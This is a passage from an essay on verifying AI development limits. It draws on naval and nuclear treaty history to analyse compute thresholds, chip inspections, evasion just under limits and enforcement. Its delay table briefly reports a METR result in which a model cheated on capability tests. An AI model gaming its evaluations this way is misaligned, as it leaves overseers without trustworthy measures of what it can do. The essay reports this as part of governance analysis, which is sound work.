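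MIRI would rather limit what models can do, but a developer learns what a model can do only after training it, when it may be too late to contain. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) also proposes a pause triggered by training compute, which it calls an indirect proxy for risk. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers a milder agreement, under which the United States and China would declare every training run above a set size and let a joint body monitor it, but could continue training. All three proposals depend on a counting rule, so the ways states evaded earlier counting rules are relevant to them.

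### What the rule leaves out

Whatever a counting rule leaves out tends to grow. The navies turned to cruisers after 1922, and the two superpowers added thousands of warheads to a frozen number of launchers after 1972. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists three ways to improve a model that a limit on training compute largely misses. Developers can use more computing for each answer during *inference*, when the finished model is run, distil a large model into a small one, or fine-tune a model for less than 1 per cent of its pre-training compute.

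MIRI's draft exempts models trained before the agreement and lets their owners keep using them and improve them with up to 10^23 FLOP of post-training. Heim and Leonie Koessler put fine-tuning at around 1 per cent of pre-training compute, so this allowance would cover an ordinary round of fine-tuning on a model that took 10^25 FLOP. They also cite estimates that post-training improvements can add as much capability as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. Owners have already made many of these improvements, so the remaining gain would be smaller, but they would have good reason to look for more. The Washington treaty had a similar effect when it let navies keep old battleships and add 3,000 tons of protection to each. The agreement would also have to count successive rounds of post-training together, or an owner could use the allowance repeatedly.

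Growth in what a rule doesn't count isn't always a response to the rule. American officials had planned their extra warheads before they signed SALT I, and OpenAI made GPT-5 smaller for commercial reasons. The motive matters for judging good faith, but the count becomes less informative either way.

Negotiators also leave things out on purpose, as they did with the weapons on bombers. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, an article by members of a research group, proposes a "hardwired pause" that would leave inference uncounted. Governments would stop the production of chips that can train models and allow chips that can only run approved ones. The old chips would gradually go out of use, which would also reduce the capacity for breakout. Inference would probably grow very fast, which the researchers accept because they want to keep the economic benefits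 of existing models. This compromise is reasonable if large amounts of inference cannot give an approved model capabilities that previously required a larger one, but Daley thinks that inference can already add new capabilities without new training.

MIRI's proposal would close more of these gaps by also restricting research. Developers could use only algorithms that existed before the agreement. To enforce that, monitors would have to understand what a training program does, which is much more intrusive than counting chips.

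### Designs just under the line

When a rule sets a threshold, builders design just below it. Battleships were declared at 35,000 tons, Japan built torpedo boats of under 600 tons, and Nvidia's H20 chip was 1 per cent below the American export limit. MIRI's draft agreement would monitor clusters equivalent to 16 or more of Nvidia's H100 chips, so we should expect developers to build clusters equivalent to 15.

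One cluster of 15 H100s would do little harm. MIRI calculates that 16 H100s running at top speed would need 730 days to perform 10^24 operations. Fifteen running at 40 per cent of top speed would need more than five years. But they could perform 10^22 operations, the level at which monitoring is supposed to start, in about three weeks. A developer with many small clusters could run a lot of unmonitored experiments, and MIRI admits that inspectors probably couldn't reliably find clusters of even 16 chips.

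A good defense of designs just under the limit is that they comply. A navy that really built to 35,000 tons kept to the treaty. Heim's argument that cutting compute reduces capability is the AI version of this defense. Its strength depends on how much capability the designer gives up, which was very little with Nvidia's H800 and a good deal with the H20.

A threshold that triggers a halt gives developers a stronger incentive to stay under it than one that triggers a reporting duty, because a developer that exceeds it by even 1 per cent must halt its whole programme. If the threshold is a test score, the developer also controls when it tests the model and how hard it tries to bring out the model's best performance. It can therefore stay under the threshold without giving anything up, which a shipyard could do only by lying about the ship.

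### Declared figures and physical checks

Germany's declared tonnages were consistent with each other but false, and the only foreign government to catch an overweight cruiser did so when the ship was in dry dock. The nuclear treaties worked better because each side could count the other's silos for itself and, later, send inspectors. According to *If you can't trust then verify*, a post on the forum LessWrong, American inspectors spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory, X-raying every container big enough to hold a banned missile. Russian inspectors checked the output of an American plant in Utah.

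For AI, the closest equivalent to inspecting a ship in dry dock is inspecting a data centre. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes inspectors counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure that none are removed. Governments could start these inspections immediately if they agreed to let the inspectors in.

A chip count sets an upper bound on training compute. Suppose that inspectors find 1,000 H100s, and the operator declares a single run of 9 × 10^23 FLOP over 30 days. At top speed the chips could have performed

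$$1{,}000\times9.89\times10^{14}\times2.59\times10^{6}\approx2.6\times10^{24}$$

operations in that time (the three factors are the number of chips, the operations each performs per second and the seconds in 30 days). The count is consistent with the declaration, but also with a run more than twice as large as MIRI's limit. If the inspectors had found only 300 chips, the most possible would have been 7.7 × 10^23, and they could have cleared the site for that month without looking at anything else. Counting chips can therefore clear a small site but can't convict a large one, just as draught marks alone couldn't convict a ship at sea.

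To settle the larger case, inspectors need records of what the chips did, which again sets inspection against secrecy. Daley notes that one cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence work and military programmes. Inspectors who read its records could learn how fast a state can mobilise its computing and where the bottlenecks are. He wants monitoring that reveals only whether the operator complied and gives the operator proof of what the monitors collected. Researchers have shown something like this for six limited tasks, but Daley calls it conjecture that it would work against a hostile state. A state that fears spying may release less data, which leaves its rival in more doubt and leads it to demand more access.

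Negotiators can always leave a difficult category out of a treaty. Early in 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which would have needed inspectors, and both countries moved their testing underground.

Lamberth and Scharre note that a state could update an AI system as soon as inspectors left, far more quickly than it could build a missile. They suggest devices that report every change, but warn that an innocent update just before a conflict could look like a violation. The time horizon and Anthropic's index are even harder to verify because there are no chips to count. An outsider could check those figures only by testing the model or reading the company's records, and would need to be sure that the company had handed over the right model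 or records.

### How much time a false figure buys

Suppose that a measure doubles every *D* months, and a developer declares it too low by a factor *r*. The declared value reaches the trigger when the true value is already *r* times the trigger. Since the measure needs log₂(*r*) doublings to grow by that factor,

$$\text{delay}=D\times\log_2(r)$$

The table sets *D* to four months for the time horizon, close to recent estimates, and to six months for training compute, the rate Heim and Koessler report. The training-compute row is based on the hypothetical developer from the section on compute thresholds above, which used 8 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training and 10.5 × 10^25 FLOP in total.

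| Source of the gap | *D* (months) | *r* | Delay (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A time horizon 20 per cent above the declared figure | 4 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Training compute that leaves out everything but pre-training | 6 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| METR's result for GPT-5.6 Sol with cheating as failure, instead of left out | 4 | 6.3 | 10.6 |
| The same result, instead of cheating as success | 4 | 24 or more | 18 or more |

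Germany designed *Bismarck* to exceed its treaty limit by about a fifth, which would have made the ship stronger for its whole life. On a measure of AI capability that doubles every four months, an excess of a fifth amounts to about one month of progress. The choice between two defensible ways of scoring the same tests can make a difference of a year and a half. Negotiators should therefore probably worry less about modest lies than about definitions, which is where SALT I went wrong over "heavy" missiles.

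The formula makes understatement look more harmless than it may be. When the developer finally halts, its model is past the trigger by the factor *r*, however quickly it got there. The formula also assumes that *r* stays constant. Suppose that developers keep moving work into uncounted forms, so that the gap itself doubles every eight months. The true measure doubles every four months, and the declared one then doubles only every eight:

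$$2^{t/4}\div2^{t/8}=2^{t/8}$$

If the trigger is 16 times today's value, the true measure passes it after 16 months and the declared measure after 32, when the true value is already 16 times the trigger. A constant 20 per cent understatement is a much smaller problem than a continuing shift into uncounted categories.

### Counting too much on purpose

Some treaty rules worked better because they overcounted, as SALT II's did with about 60 silos in Ukraine. New START counted actual warheads, which was more accurate, but that count lasted only as long as the inspections did.

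Lamberth and Scharre apply this to weapons that use AI. An inspector can't easily tell a small drone that uses AI from one that doesn't, so states that feared swarms of AI drones could ban all small armed drones. Several Cold War treaties similarly limited whole classes of missiles, whether or not they carried nuclear warheads.

MIRI's limit is over-inclusive in the same way. It is far below the compute of today's best models, which MIRI doesn't regard as dangerous in the relevant sense. MIRI chose such a low limit mainly because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs. The known scaling laws predict how a model's statistical errors fall as its training grows, but not which abilities appear, and they assume that algorithms and data stay the same. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake.

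MIRI also expects the limit to weaken before anyone signs it. It cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold each year, and it imagines an agreement taking effect in one or two years. At that rate, after two years, a run of 10^24 FLOP would produce a model as capable as one trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP today. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took less than that, roughly 4 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP, so most of the margin between the limit and today's frontier could disappear during the negotiations.

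MIRI concedes that a limit set too low would give up a great deal of value, far more than the Soviet Union lost when 60 of its silos were miscounted. A low limit also makes violations harder to detect, because 1,000 chips attract much less attention than 100,000. The hardwired pause proposal argues that a cheater would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, but that estimate is for a model well beyond today's frontier. Breaking MIRI's limit would take about a month with 1,000 chips.

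Counting by type also shifted the arguments to whether the SS-25 and the RS-24 were new types. MIRI's draft leaves room to exempt safety tests, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, so we should expect developers to describe their work as belonging to these categories.

Heim and Koessler, who want compute thresholds mainly as a first filter, would accept precautionary restrictions that regulators can lift if a model proves harmless. That limits the harm from over-counting, but it makes the final decision depend on tests of the model, which are easier to dispute than compute figures. Al Ramiah and colleagues would keep compute as the trigger and use broad capability tests to reset the threshold, lowering it when a developer matches the previous best model with less compute. But a developer who finds such a saving has a reason to hide it, because publishing it would lower the threshold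 for everyone, including that developer.

### What happens after detection

Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Quantify* that an arms control agreement is only as strong as its ability to verify compliance, but the treaty record suggests that verification isn't enough. Britain found that *Gorizia* was overweight and did not complain. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) write in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* that the other powers knew about Germany's violations of the Versailles treaty but lacked the political will to act on them.

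Daley proposes that the parties agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what follows from it, with consequences that rise in steps, such as tighter inspection and then the loss of access to the other side's markets. He also stresses speed, because a system that detects a banned run only after the developer has trained and copied the model provides "information, not a warning". The old procedures would have been far too slow. The commission that SALT created took until early 1977 to settle a question about silos that American satellites had raised in 1973, while a thousand H100s at 40 per cent of top speed reach 10^24 FLOP in 29 days.

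An automatic response would be faster, but it could also act on a disputed test score or a mistake like the American belief that Japan was fortifying its Pacific islands. Daley's steps are a sensible answer, since extra inspection does little harm if the alarm is false. For a run that takes a month, though, the first step would have to come within days and include the power to suspend the run.

The United States and China have not got that far. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported in mid-November that an emergency mechanism for the two governments to notify each other of serious AI incidents, discussed in September, was not yet working. After the leaders met in Shenzhen that month, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree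 on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this agreement. It is therefore weaker than Brezhnev's promise about the Backfire bomber, which was in writing. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) concludes that the planned talks and communication channel are not arms control, because they include no verification or enforcement.

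### Where ships and models differ

A battleship took years to build and stayed in view for twenty more. A developer can train a model in weeks, inside a building that looks the same whatever runs there, and copy it in hours. Lamberth and Scharre conclude that controls on compute work best before training, because running a finished model takes far less compute. Meta's LLaMA model leaked onto the internet despite the company's attempts to limit access. An overweight cruiser that escaped detection was only one ship, but a banned model that escapes detection may be copied any number of times.

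Another difference is that companies build AI models, whereas governments built the warships. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) separates two kinds of checking that writers on AI often confuse. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that civilian nuclear programmes within a state stay civilian, whereas arms control lets states check each other. An AI agreement would need both, because a company could deceive its own government as well as the foreign one. A government deceived in this way would honestly submit a report as false as Germany's.

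States may also have different motives in AI than in arms control. Daley argues that some nuclear agreements rested on rough parity, with each side able to destroy the other. If a lead in AI could become a lasting monopoly, the leader would have little reason to accept even monitoring. He therefore applies the history to methods of verification and not to strategy. The naval powers did accept unequal limits in 1922, but Japan left when it could no longer get better terms.

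Limits on AI have some advantages over limits on warships. A designer who had to take 5,000 tons off a battleship could recover part of the loss with a lighter structure. By Heim and Koessler's argument, a developer held to less compute could recover some of its loss only by finding a better training method.

The supply of chips is also much more concentrated than shipbuilding ever was. According to the hardwired pause proposal, one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the most advanced machines for printing chips, and it depends on a single German firm for the mirrors. Lamberth and Scharre add that controls on chips can work even if some chips are smuggled, because a few are not enough to train a leading model. That argument is strong for limits near the frontier but weak for a limit as low as MIRI's.

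### Treaty, talks or export controls

Dodge and Hochberg draw the most hostile conclusion from the record, arguing that China would sign an AI agreement to cheat. American courts would enforce the agreement in the United States, they argue, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese developers ignored it. They want the United States to restrict its adversaries' access to the technology unilaterally and to develop AI as fast as possible.

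Japan and Germany cheated on a scale that Britain and the United States did not, and a closed political system makes violations easier to hide. But Versailles is a poor precedent for a negotiated agreement, because the victors imposed it. The US Navy also listed *Lexington* and *Saratoga* at 3,000 tons below their real weight, which counts against the claim that American institutions "precluded any form of cheating." The United States became less certain about Russia's warheads after New START's inspections and declarations ended, which is hard to reconcile with Dodge and Hochberg's claim that treaties reduced what Washington could learn about the weapons they covered. Unilateral export controls are counting rules too, and Nvidia redesigned its chips to fit within them.

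R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* accepts talks but says American officials should never agree to binding commitments or verifiable metrics. Its model is the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, which was useful without producing any treaties. This approach would avoid the problems described here, because there would be no proxy to evade, but it would also place no limits on either country.

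Others want limits but doubt that they will come soon through a treaty. In *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Shapira interviews Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who had questioned leading arms control negotiators. The brothers expect no treaty, partly because the Senate would have to approve it. They think that a deadly accident might push Trump and Xi into a quick deal, but that the technology to verify China's compliance doesn't yet exist. In late November 2026 Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, called on Congress to pause advanced AI development, while Trump said that the United States opposed anything that would "control or stifle" it.

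Martin and Kelly (2026) are more hopeful. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they maintain that outsiders can verify and independently audit limits on the development of frontier AI. Panda agrees that the technical work is valuable but thinks that politics, at home and abroad, has been the main obstacle to nuclear verification and will probably be the main one for AI. Even so, he wants the technical work done before a political opening appears. Daley proposes that national agencies, companies and independent scientists start testing now what each monitoring method can detect, what it gives away and how quickly it warns. As a precedent, he cites a group of scientists who spent two decades testing ways to detect nuclear explosions before governments wrote those methods into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. He thinks a similar group for AI would have to work in much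 shorter cycles.
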